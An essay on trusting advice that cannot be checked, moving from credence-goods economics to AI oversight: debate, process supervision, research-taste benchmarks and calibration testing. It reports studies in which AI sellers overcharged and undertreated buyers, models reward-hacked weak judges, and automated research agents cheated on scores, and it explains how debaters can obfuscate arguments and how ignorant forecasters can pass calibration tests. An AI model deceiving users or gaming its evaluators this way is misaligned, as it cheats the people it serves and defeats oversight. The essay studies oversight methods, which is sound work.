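People have long bought advice that they can't check. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term *credence good* for a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.

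Car repair is the usual example. A car breaks down and needs only a small adjustment, but the mechanic replaces the entire engine. The car now runs, so the driver is satisfied. As Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, explain, the driver can see that the problem has gone but can't see whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. They distinguish three ways to cheat such a customer:

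- *Undertreatment*: the mechanic does too little, and the car still doesn't work.
- *Overtreatment*: the mechanic does more than the car needs.
- *Overcharging*: the mechanic does a small repair and bills for a large one.

Driving the car exposes only undertreatment.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer collect evidence that this matters in practice. The Department of Transportation estimated from a survey that more than half of American car repairs were unnecessary. In Switzerland, the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations. Another study found that caesarean rates responded to how much more insurers paid for caesareans than for normal births. The Swiss figure could partly reflect differences in health or attitudes to surgery. Still, garages and surgeons had been in business for generations when researchers gathered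 this evidence, and their customers' experience had apparently not stopped unnecessary work.

Economists disagree about how far competition can solve the problem. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, honest sellers outcompete dishonest ones if three conditions hold: customers are alike, it is inefficient to get the diagnosis from one expert and the repair from another, and customers either can see which repair they got or have legal protection against one that doesn't work. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) model customers who can't assess the service they need before or after buying it, and find that no equilibrium is free of fraud, even when suppliers compete.

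### Testing the market in a laboratory

In *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested these ideas with 936 students. In each group, four sellers and four buyers played 16 rounds. Each round, every buyer had either a small or a large problem, with equal probability, and only the seller could tell which. A small repair cost the seller 2 points and fixed only small problems, while a large repair cost 6 and fixed both. A buyer whose problem was solved gained 10 points, minus the price. Anyone who didn't trade got 1.6 points.

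Without protective rules, sellers most often posted prices of 6 for the small repair and 8 for the large one. At those prices, a seller who faces a large problem earns 2 points by fixing it. If the seller does the small repair but charges for the large one, the seller earns 6, and the buyer loses 8 and knows what happened. But a buyer who pays 8 and has the problem solved ends up with 2 points whether the problem was large or the seller overcharged for a small one. Buyers can't use their earnings to distinguish these cases, however many rounds they play.

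Dulleck and colleagues switched four features on and off, which gave 16 versions of the market:

- With *liability*, sellers had to solve the problem.
- With *verifiability*, they had to charge for the repair they had actually done. (Buyers still didn't learn whether they had needed it.)
- With *reputation*, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- With *competition*, buyers could choose among all four sellers.

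Six of the versions show the main pattern. Efficiency here is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved.

| Rule | Competition and reputation? | Undertreatment of large problems | Efficiency | Buyer's average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 53% | 18% | 1.00 |
| None | Yes | 64% | 14% | 0.94 |
| Verifiability | No | 60% | 16% | 1.06 |
| Verifiability | Yes | 36% | 46% | 2.59 |
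| Liability | No | Impossible | 84% | 2.12 |
| Liability | Yes | Impossible | 96% | 4.71 |

Without either rule, buyers would have earned more by not trading. They learned from experience, but mostly to stay out of the market. In the versions without liability, competition or reputation, they traded 57% of the time after a successful repair but only 32% after an undertreatment. About a quarter of sellers in the market with no rules gave the right repair in every round, but buyers there had no way to recognise them. Letting buyers recognise and choose sellers brought many buyers back to the market but did not make it more efficient.

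The experiment lasted about an hour and a half, so it can't show what buyers would learn over decades. But it gave them immediate feedback and 16 tries at the same problem, far more than a hospital board gets.

### AI sellers and AI buyers

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran a one-round version in which people bought from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. He told the model to maximise the seller's earnings. Without protective rules, between 44% and 50% of buyers approached an AI seller, compared with 66% who approached a human one. Their wariness was justified, because the model always chose the small repair and charged for the large one, whereas only 15 to 20% of human sellers chose to overcharge.

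The buyers' caution was also easy to overcome. In one version with verifiability, Erlei gave the model data on human sellers' prices. The model then charged 4 for the small repair and 8 for the large one, so it made the same profit on both and seemed to have no reason to cheat. The share of buyers who approached it rose to 67%, about the same as for human sellers, but it still chose the small repair every time.

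*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) returned to 16 rounds and used GPT-5.1, also an older model now, for both buyers and sellers. In the market with competition but no other protection, AI sellers with no stated goal undertreated almost 100% of large problems, compared with 73% for the human sellers of 2011. The AI buyers responded mainly to price. Once prices fell far enough, nearly all of them traded, even when the sellers kept cheating them.

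Reputation had no consistent effect. When Erlei and Meub told sellers to maximise their own earnings, a group of four buyers who could recognise the sellers earned 55 points over the 16 rounds, compared with about 102 if they had never traded. When sellers had no stated goal, being able to recognise them raised the buyers' total from 103 to 184.

The sellers' instructions mattered much more. When Erlei and Meub told the sellers to care only about fairness, undertreatment fell below 5%, whether or not buyers could recognise them. The sellers were models playing a role in a game, so their fraud rates don't measure how often an AI assistant would cheat a real user. But the game shows that a market can settle into steady trade even when buyers see their losses every round and fail to discipline the sellers.

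Liability is the one remedy that worked well for both people and AI. In Erlei's experiment, it raised the share of buyers who approached a seller to about 78%, whether the seller was a person or a model. But the rules of these experiments prevented sellers from leaving a problem unsolved. In real life, a customer has to notice the failure and prove it, and Erlei and Meub point out that fraud or negligence by an expert is often impossible to prove. A driver whose car still won't start has a reasonable chance of proving the failure, but a hospital board that regrets its merger would have to show a court how the two hospitals would have done if they had stayed separate.

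## The case for judging the reasoning before acting

A hospital board can read an adviser's argument for a merger before it votes, even though it may never be able to prove in court that the merger was a mistake. To do so, it doesn't need to know how the two hospitals would have done apart. Supporters of process oversight think people should rely on this kind of checking wherever results are missing.

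Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for reviewing scientific literature, sets out the view at length in *The spectrum* (2022). It points out that people already trust many conclusions because of the reasoning behind them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it. Nobody can watch the oldest stone tools being made, so archaeologists date them by the layer of sediment around them, and date the layer by iron-bearing minerals that preserve a record of the Earth's magnetic field.

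Ought says that gathering outcome data on policy, institutional planning and forecasts over decades is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". It therefore wants to break such tasks into short pieces that make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate and correct each one. It also expects this to be safer, because a model that isn't rewarded for measured outcomes has no incentive to tamper with the measurements.

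### Checking one recommendation

Suppose an AI model advises the boards of two hospitals to merge the hospitals on the grounds that fewer patients will die of heart attacks. A careful check of this advice has three stages.

**List the claims.** The boards ask the model to break its argument into statements that somebody could check separately:

- A. When German hospitals changed owner, deaths within 30 days of a heart attack fell by 1.24 percentage points relative to other hospitals.
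- B. The two hospitals are similar to the German ones.
- C. Sending all heart-attack patients to one site would add less than five minutes to the average ambulance journey.
- D. The merger won't cost more lives elsewhere than it saves in cardiology.

Judging the reasoning means checking each claim. Anyone can look up claim A, and would find that the figure is right but uncertain. Ambulance records can settle most of claim C. Checking claim B takes somebody who knows hospitals, and claim D is nearly as hard to settle as the original question.

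**The boards check whether the claims support the conclusion.** They assume that every claim is true and ask whether merging could still be a bad idea. It could, because the German hospitals changed owner but didn't necessarily combine departments, which these two hospitals plan to do, and because the list leaves out waiting times.

Even a sound argument can be weaker than it looks. If the recommendation depends on all four claims, and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

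The boards need to see the evidence as well as the argument. The shoppers who rated Liang and colleagues' chatbot straight after talking to it also judged its advice before acting on it, but they couldn't catch its false claim about the televisions because they didn't have the product table.

### The experiments in mathematics

Most of the early evidence on process oversight comes from training models to do mathematics. Uesato and colleagues found that models trained only on final answers reached correct answers through faulty reasoning more often than models trained on worked solutions. They also added a *reward model*, a second model that scores solutions. They trained one version on the judgments of people who saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's attempt, and marked the first major mistake. They trained another only on whether the final answer was right.

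Both versions worked well. In the best systems, which started from human worked solutions, the model trained with step labels got 12.9% of final answers wrong, and 3.8% of its correct answers had faulty reasoning. With the reward model trained on final answers, the figures were 12.7% and 3.4%. That reward model had apparently learned to check steps anyway, since its judgements agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a good step was easier for it than working out the answer.

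Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI then tried the method on harder problems, using 800,000 human labels for individual steps. They generated many solutions to each problem and used a reward model to choose one. The reward model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78% of a representative set of test problems. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reports that this model beat one trained on final answers, and that its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. OpenAI added that it was unknown how far these results would apply to other subjects.

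There are good reasons to doubt that Uesato and colleagues' result carries over to advice. The people marking the steps in their experiment had a correct solution to refer to, and a merger has none. Mathematics is also unusual in that bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer, so rewarding right answers tends to reward good reasoning too. With advice, a bad step can improve the measured result. For example, an adviser that flatters the board may get a higher rating.

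It is also unclear who would label the steps. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), which uses proof-checking software to label them, most labels come either from people or from sampled continuations. In the second method, a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step gets a good label if most of the attempts end in the right answer. This method still relies on verifying outcomes, so to label one step of a merger, somebody would have to carry out the rest of the merger dozens of times. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the same difficulty for AI agents outside mathematics, where developers often can't tell whether a single action was correct and have to estimate this from the eventual outcome.

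### A theorem about the two kinds of feedback

One argument for process feedback is that it contains more information than outcome feedback. Telling a model only that a 50-step plan failed doesn't identify which step caused the failure. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this difference matters less than people had assumed.

The paper compares two sets of records. One gives the true reward for every step, and the other gives only the total for each complete attempt. The method finds the step rewards that best fit the totals, then uses them as if they had been supplied. This is similar to working out the price of milk from receipts that list the items but show only the total, which is possible with enough different baskets.

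With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimating how well a strategy will do is at most

constant × H^1.5 × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

- H is the number of steps.
- n is the number of complete attempts on record.
- M is the number of possible reward models under consideration.
- C measures how well the records cover the strategy. It is the largest ratio between how often the strategy takes some action in some situation and how often that happens in the records.

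If the number of steps doubles and everything else stays the same, the same guarantee needs eight times as many records. This growth is polynomial, whereas earlier analyses had suggested it could be exponential. Learning from outcomes is therefore statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

The theorem assumes that outcomes are available, since every record must include the total reward. If nobody can score a finished merger, n is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound also fails for an action that never appears in the records, because C is then infinite. So Jia and colleagues weaken the case for process feedback where results exist, but not Ought's main argument, which is about tasks without results.

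### Debate between AI systems

A long argument may have thousands of steps, and the boards can't check them all. *Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to find the step that matters. Two AI models defend opposite answers, and a judge, a person or a weaker model, decides which one wins. Developers can also use the verdict as a reward in training. Debate is a form of *scalable oversight*, a group of methods meant to let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided.

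*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first model defends the function by tracing through it line by line. The second picks out one line, which calls a library of shared code, and says the library doesn't behave as the first model claims. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the program runs on a different version, so the judge has to check only the version number.

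A lie should be harder to defend than the truth because the liar has to defend every point the opponent might attack, while the opponent has to find only one that fails. If each exchange halves the part in dispute, ten exchanges will narrow a dispute over a 1,000-step argument to about one step.

Debate fails when a dishonest debater splits an easy question into claims so difficult that neither side can find the false one, even if both know it is there. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

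The *prover-estimator* version changes what the opponent has to do:

1. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and breaks her argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question simple enough for a person to judge.

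Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If he suspects there is one, he can give low probabilities to many claims, and Alice loses unless she can show that one of those probabilities is unreasonable. Hiding a flaw where nobody can find it therefore doesn't help her.

Under their assumptions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. They also prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice without needing much more computing power than she has. (A revised version in 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem, which came from the original definition of stability.)

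The drawback is that some correct arguments lose. Alice can't win with an argument for merging the hospitals if merging is a good idea when claim B is 70% likely but a bad one when it is 65% likely. This seems reasonable, because nobody can estimate the probability of claim B that precisely. But rejecting the argument leaves the hospitals separate, and nobody has shown that this is better either.

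### How well judges do

The proofs assume that a person judges the final question correctly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft policy in the 1970s. Each participant chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. In a comparison group, participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one.

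| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved participants' accuracy, while advice from a single adviser did not. But guessing would be right half the time, so individual judges did only modestly better than they would have by guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the single-adviser group, so it had more mistakes to correct. Discussing the debate afterwards didn't help, with 63.0% of participants right before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Confidence was more useful. Of all the participants who judged alone or went on to a discussion, 61.3% were right after the debate, compared with 75% of the most confident quarter or so.

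Results for AI judges were mixed. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Still, a single critique gave almost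 all of the benefit, so a board could get most of it by asking another capable model what is wrong with the advice.

Letting the advisers change their minds may also help. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. Weak AI judges scored 49.2% after a standard debate, about the same as picking one of the two models at random. They scored 57.0% when each model made its case independently, and 62.1% when the two models worked together to find the source of their disagreement.

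Judging contributed little to that improvement, though. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted the agreed answer. Following the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly better than the whole procedure. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are trying to be honest, and warn that both can settle on the same wrong answer.

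Debate may be more valuable in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker judge model. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. But Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because length swayed the judge.

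All these experiments used questions with known answers, because scoring the judges required them. Elasky and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that their explanation holds where no program can check the answer.

### Evidence that shares an error

Bowkis and colleagues have two objections to relying on debate and similar methods for hard judgements about AI safety. Irving, who helped invent debate, is a co-author.

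Their first objection is that some of the smaller questions still need judgement. A safety assessment might depend on how relevant an experiment on one model is to a more powerful one, and experts may disagree about that even after reading everything. Claim B in the merger argument is similar. Breaking up the problem still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how often that is true for safety research.

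The other objection is that judgments of the smaller claims can be hard to combine into a judgment of the conclusion. Debate usually treats an argument as a deduction, in which the conclusion is true if all the smaller claims are. But advice more often depends on several studies, each of which makes the conclusion somewhat more likely, and these are easy to combine only if their errors are independent.

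Suppose the model supports its recommendation with ten studies, all finding that mergers reduce deaths. Each study adjusts for how ill the patients were, and so assumes that merged hospitals record illness as they did before merging. If they start recording more diagnoses per patient, their patients will look sicker on paper, and the adjusted death rate will fall even though just as many people die. Say there is a 20% chance that this assumption is false, which would make any study that relies on it worthless.

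If each study had its own separate assumption with a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten were worthless would be

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001, or about 1 in 10 million.

But they all share one assumption, so the chance that all of them are worthless is 0.2, or 1 in 5. Adding a hundred more studies of the same kind would not change that. Adding one study that counted deaths without adjusting for recorded illness, and that had its own independent 20% chance of being worthless, would reduce the chance to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 1 in 25.

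Bowkis and colleagues mention a partial remedy, the *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram that shows which pieces of evidence depend on one another and how strongly. It works for connections that somebody has thought of. The boards could also make the evidence easier to combine by asking the model to pick the few studies that matter most, but then they would have to trust its selection. A critic may not notice the shared assumption, especially if it is another copy of the model that wrote the advice.

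### What the boards can do

Uesato and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not show what actually drove its answer, so checking it is a better way to judge the argument than to judge the model. But the boards mainly need to know whether the argument is good, and they can do several things to find out before voting. They can reject the advice if the German figure is wrong or the conclusion doesn't follow. They can also ask a different model to attack the argument, and look for evidence that doesn't share its assumptions.

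They can also test parts of the argument, even though no result will ever test all of it. An ambulance service could settle claim C for very little money by driving the longer route for a month and timing it. For claim B, the boards can only ask people who know hospitals well, preferably several who answer separately. If those people are wrong, the merged hospital's results probably won't show it.

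## The case for trusting a record on questions that can be checked

The boards would probably choose those people by their records. If a manager correctly predicted the cost of the last three hospital buildings, the board will listen to that manager about the merger, even though a merger is a different kind of project. Drivers often trust a mechanic about the gearbox because he was right about the brakes. For AI, the argument is that a model that does well on questions people can check has earned some trust on questions they can't.

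### Amodei's argument from wider training

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects the skill itself to carry over. He explained why in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. GPT-1, an early language model, learned from a narrow set of texts (mostly fan fiction, as Amodei remembers it), and getting better at those didn't help it much with other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of internet text and began to do things nobody had trained it to do. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, a crude form of statistical regression.

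Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is developing in the same way. Developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. He says they are trying to train the model on enough skills that it becomes good at the rest without training on them.

Dario Amodei gives a 90% chance that within ten years AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". Part of his remaining doubt is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He is almost certain AI will succeed at those too, because "we already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". Dwarkesh Patel objected that someone who really believed this wouldn't keep treating verifiable tasks as a separate group. Amodei replied that generalization can be partial, and that in the bad case models would master everything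 verifiable but only some of the rest. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Amodei is mostly right, but adds in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that models tend to work less well on tasks unlike those they trained on.

Another reason to expect some transfer is that many checkable tasks have uncheckable parts. For example, scientists constantly have to decide whether an experiment measures what they think it does. A commenter on *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research* pointed out that ordinary science depends on such conceptual work, so companies will have a commercial reason to make AI good at it. But the commenter thought that training on experimental results alone would teach AI to do this work only by luck.

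### A table with an empty column

In reply to Amodei, Bowkis and colleagues argue that models learned to write well from feedback on writing, which is a simpler explanation than a skill carrying over from mathematics and code. Good writing is hard to define, but people can tell it from bad writing, and developers train models on their ratings.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the *true task*, which people want done, from the *training proxy*, a related task that is easier to score. Suppose the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it learns enough about honesty to design a better test. But if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the agent will still learn to predict their results.

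Measuring transfer would require scoring several models on both the proxy and the true task, then checking whether the two scores rise together. For an overall safety assessment, there are no scores on the true task. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward: understanding generalisation well enough to predict it, or finding better ways to judge the true task. Both remain open problems.

Amodei could still be right that transfer works, but nobody would be able to confirm it for the tasks where it matters most. The available evidence comes from intermediate tasks, which no program can score but experts can judge, perhaps badly.

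### Research with a score

AI agents already do well at safety research when their work is scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a goal instead of doing what the user wants). Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again.

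For each test of the behaviour, the score was

share of gap closed = (result after training − result before) ÷ (1 − result before)

where 1 is a perfect result. A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed 60% of the gap. The agents had three to five tests per behaviour and tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall.

In the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the agents' best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents beat the researchers' best idea on all seven behaviours the researchers covered,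 after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't try an idea and revise it. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

The agents didn't seem to need help choosing a direction either. They did about as well in 30 runs where they picked their own idea as in 30 runs that started from a researcher's. An agent that gets 150 attempts, with a score after each, hardly needs good research judgement to do this, because only one attempt has to succeed.

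People still have to choose the tests. The first version of the paper said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The revised version refers instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is fairer. When the agents optimised a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. *Automated Alignment Runs Are Hard to Study*, which describes three similar projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that the metric often failed to capture the aim of the task, and that agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

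### Research without a score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher who felt strongly confident had scored one at least two points above the other. A model is right if it prefers the higher-scored proposal.

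The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. Baig and colleagues could not distinguish the other 18 from chance. Even 60% is unimpressive, because if 19 people judged the 92 pairs by tossing coins, the best of them would reach 60% about half the time. In Fable's favour, its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

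Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Models may therefore have somewhat better judgement than their scores suggest.

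### Whether the experts are right

The researchers' preferences are an unreliable standard. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements made with strong confidence after discussion, and to 77% for the pairs in the final test, which Baig and colleagues had selected because people were likely to agree on them.

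Baig and colleagues checked each judgement against those of researchers who had taken part in a different discussion, so the rise wasn't simply a matter of people persuading each other. Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody didn't know about earlier work, both of which a conversation can fix. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would generalise, which doing the research might settle. In another 21% they put different weights on importance, novelty and the chance of success, and doing the research wouldn't settle those differences.

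The schedule also allowed only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, so the test measures whether a model's judgments match those of ten people. That is useful for building a model to stand in for their feedback, one of the uses Baig and colleagues have in mind. But if safety researchers share a mistaken belief, as physicists did about the aether, a model that correctly rejected it would score lower.

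Other standards have faults too. *TastyBench* asks models to predict how quickly papers will gain citations. Models do badly at that too, but its authors suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. Those reviewers at least had a whole paper to judge, but their scores are still opinions.

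### Equal scores, unequal work

Experts' judgments are more reliable when they assess finished work of a kind they do themselves. Suppose two models tie on a set of benchmarks. A company then gives both models tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand, against the standard it expects of its employees. One model averages 60% and the other 80%, a difference that anyone choosing by benchmark record would have missed.

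At least one current model may be less useful than its test results suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. If so, this could raise its score on any benchmark that uses such graders without making its work more useful.

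### Testing models on finished research

Existing results that the model hasn't seen might replace expert opinion. Each model has a *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data end. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking the notes, drafts and code from a research project that finished after that date, and measuring how well an agent continues the work compared with the people who did it.

A commenter on *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* gave an example involving DiffPure, a method of protecting image-recognition systems from images doctored to fool them, and DiffAttack, a later method that gets past it. An examiner could ask a model whose training stopped after DiffPure but before DiffAttack how to beat DiffPure, then compare its proposal with DiffAttack. The examiner could also ask the same question of people who don't know the answer.

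*IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a much larger test of this kind, which compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that people published in the same research area in 2026. The agents had read the area's literature up to the end of 2025. They fell well short of the human researchers, and were better at finding the directions that people went on to pursue than at turning those directions into concrete approaches.

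A proposal that matches no later paper could be a bad idea or a brilliant one that nobody has tried. *IdeaTaste* therefore had experts review proposals and real papers without knowing which were which, and the experts rated the unmatched proposals lowest. This suggests that most of them were bad ideas, but the test relied on expert opinion for exactly the proposals that couldn't be scored against later papers.

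In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built 80 choices between possible next research steps from 19 recent papers, and used them mainly to describe what models prefer. One recurring preference was for scaling up a result or extending it to new settings.

Tests on finished research leave out several things:

- *Failures.* If twenty teams try an approach and only the one that succeeds publishes, the approach looks far better than it is.
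- *Alternatives.* A model might propose an attack on DiffPure that works better than DiffAttack and lose marks for being different.
- *Leaks.* It is hard to know what a model has seen. A commenter on *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research* noticed that one of its charts listed a paper from December 2025 as memorised by Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out in October.
- *Questions without answers.* A project gets into the test only if it produced a result, usually within a year or two.

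Better records of failed projects would help with the first of these gaps, and stricter dating would help with leaks. The last gap is by design. A model could do extremely well on every finished project in machine learning without ever being asked a question like the one about the hospital merger.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

Even on questions that do have answers, a good record can mislead. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that, for example, 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Suppose two advisers each forecast whether 100 building projects will finish on time, and 60 of them do:

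| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 60% for every project | 90% for 50 projects, 30% for the other 50 |
| Projects that finished on time | 60 of 100 | 45 of the first 50, 15 of the others |
| Calibrated? | Yes | Yes |
| Average Brier penalty | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Both advisers are perfectly calibrated, but A is useless to anyone who has to choose which projects to fund.

Adviser A at least knew that about 60% of projects finish on time. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can get as close to perfect calibration as they like in the long run, however those events turn out, provided they choose their forecasts partly at random.

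In a simplified version of the method, the forecaster looks through their own record for two neighbouring numbers, say 50% and 60%, such that events given 50% have happened slightly too often and events given 60% not often enough. They then pick one of the two at random. If the event happens, it improves the record at 60% and worsens the record at 50%, and if it doesn't, the reverse. With the right odds of picking each number, the expected gains and losses roughly cancel whether or not the event happens, so the errors never build up. The forecaster needs only their past scores to do this, and doesn't have to know anything about the events being forecast.

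Stricter tests don't solve the problem. Suppose an examiner announces a test in advance and bases the verdict on a fixed number of forecasts and outcomes. Suppose also that someone who knows the true probabilities would pass at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that someone who knows nothing can then also pass at least 95% of the time.

The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature, which nature wins if the forecaster fails. A forecaster who knew nature's strategy could report the true probabilities and pass 95% of the time. A standard theorem about two-player games then guarantees that a single random strategy does equally well whatever nature does. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who knows how often the opponent picks each move can at least break even on average, and so can a player who doesn't know this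 but picks each move at random a third of the time.

This doesn't mean that well-calibrated advisers are usually frauds. An ignorant forecaster has to set out to beat the test, and finding a strategy that works may take a great deal of computation. Examiners can also tell informed forecasters from ignorant ones if they slightly relax the test's requirements or can rule out some kinds of probabilities in advance, according to the summary in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026). But training rewards models for passing tests, so a pass shouldn't count as proof of knowledge.

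Comparing two experts works much better. Babichenko cites results showing that a test can identify which of two forecasters is better informed. One way is to divide the probability B gave each outcome by the probability A gave it, then multiply the ratios together. If B rated a project at 90% and A rated it at 60%, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 when the project finishes on time, which favours B. When it is late, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, which counts against B. Over all 100 projects, the product is about 800 million in B's favour.

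A hospital board could therefore learn more by giving two models the same questions than by looking at one model's calibration. It should include a simple rule such as "always say 60%" as a third competitor, because the better of two models may still know very little. (If the advisers recommend actions instead of giving forecasts, the comparison is harder, since only the chosen action has a result.)

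### When a record should carry over

A model that wins such a comparison is more accurate on questions whose answers can be checked. That may be a reason to trust it about the merger, depending on how similar the questions are, what the model's training rewarded, and whether the model can distinguish answers people will check from those they won't.

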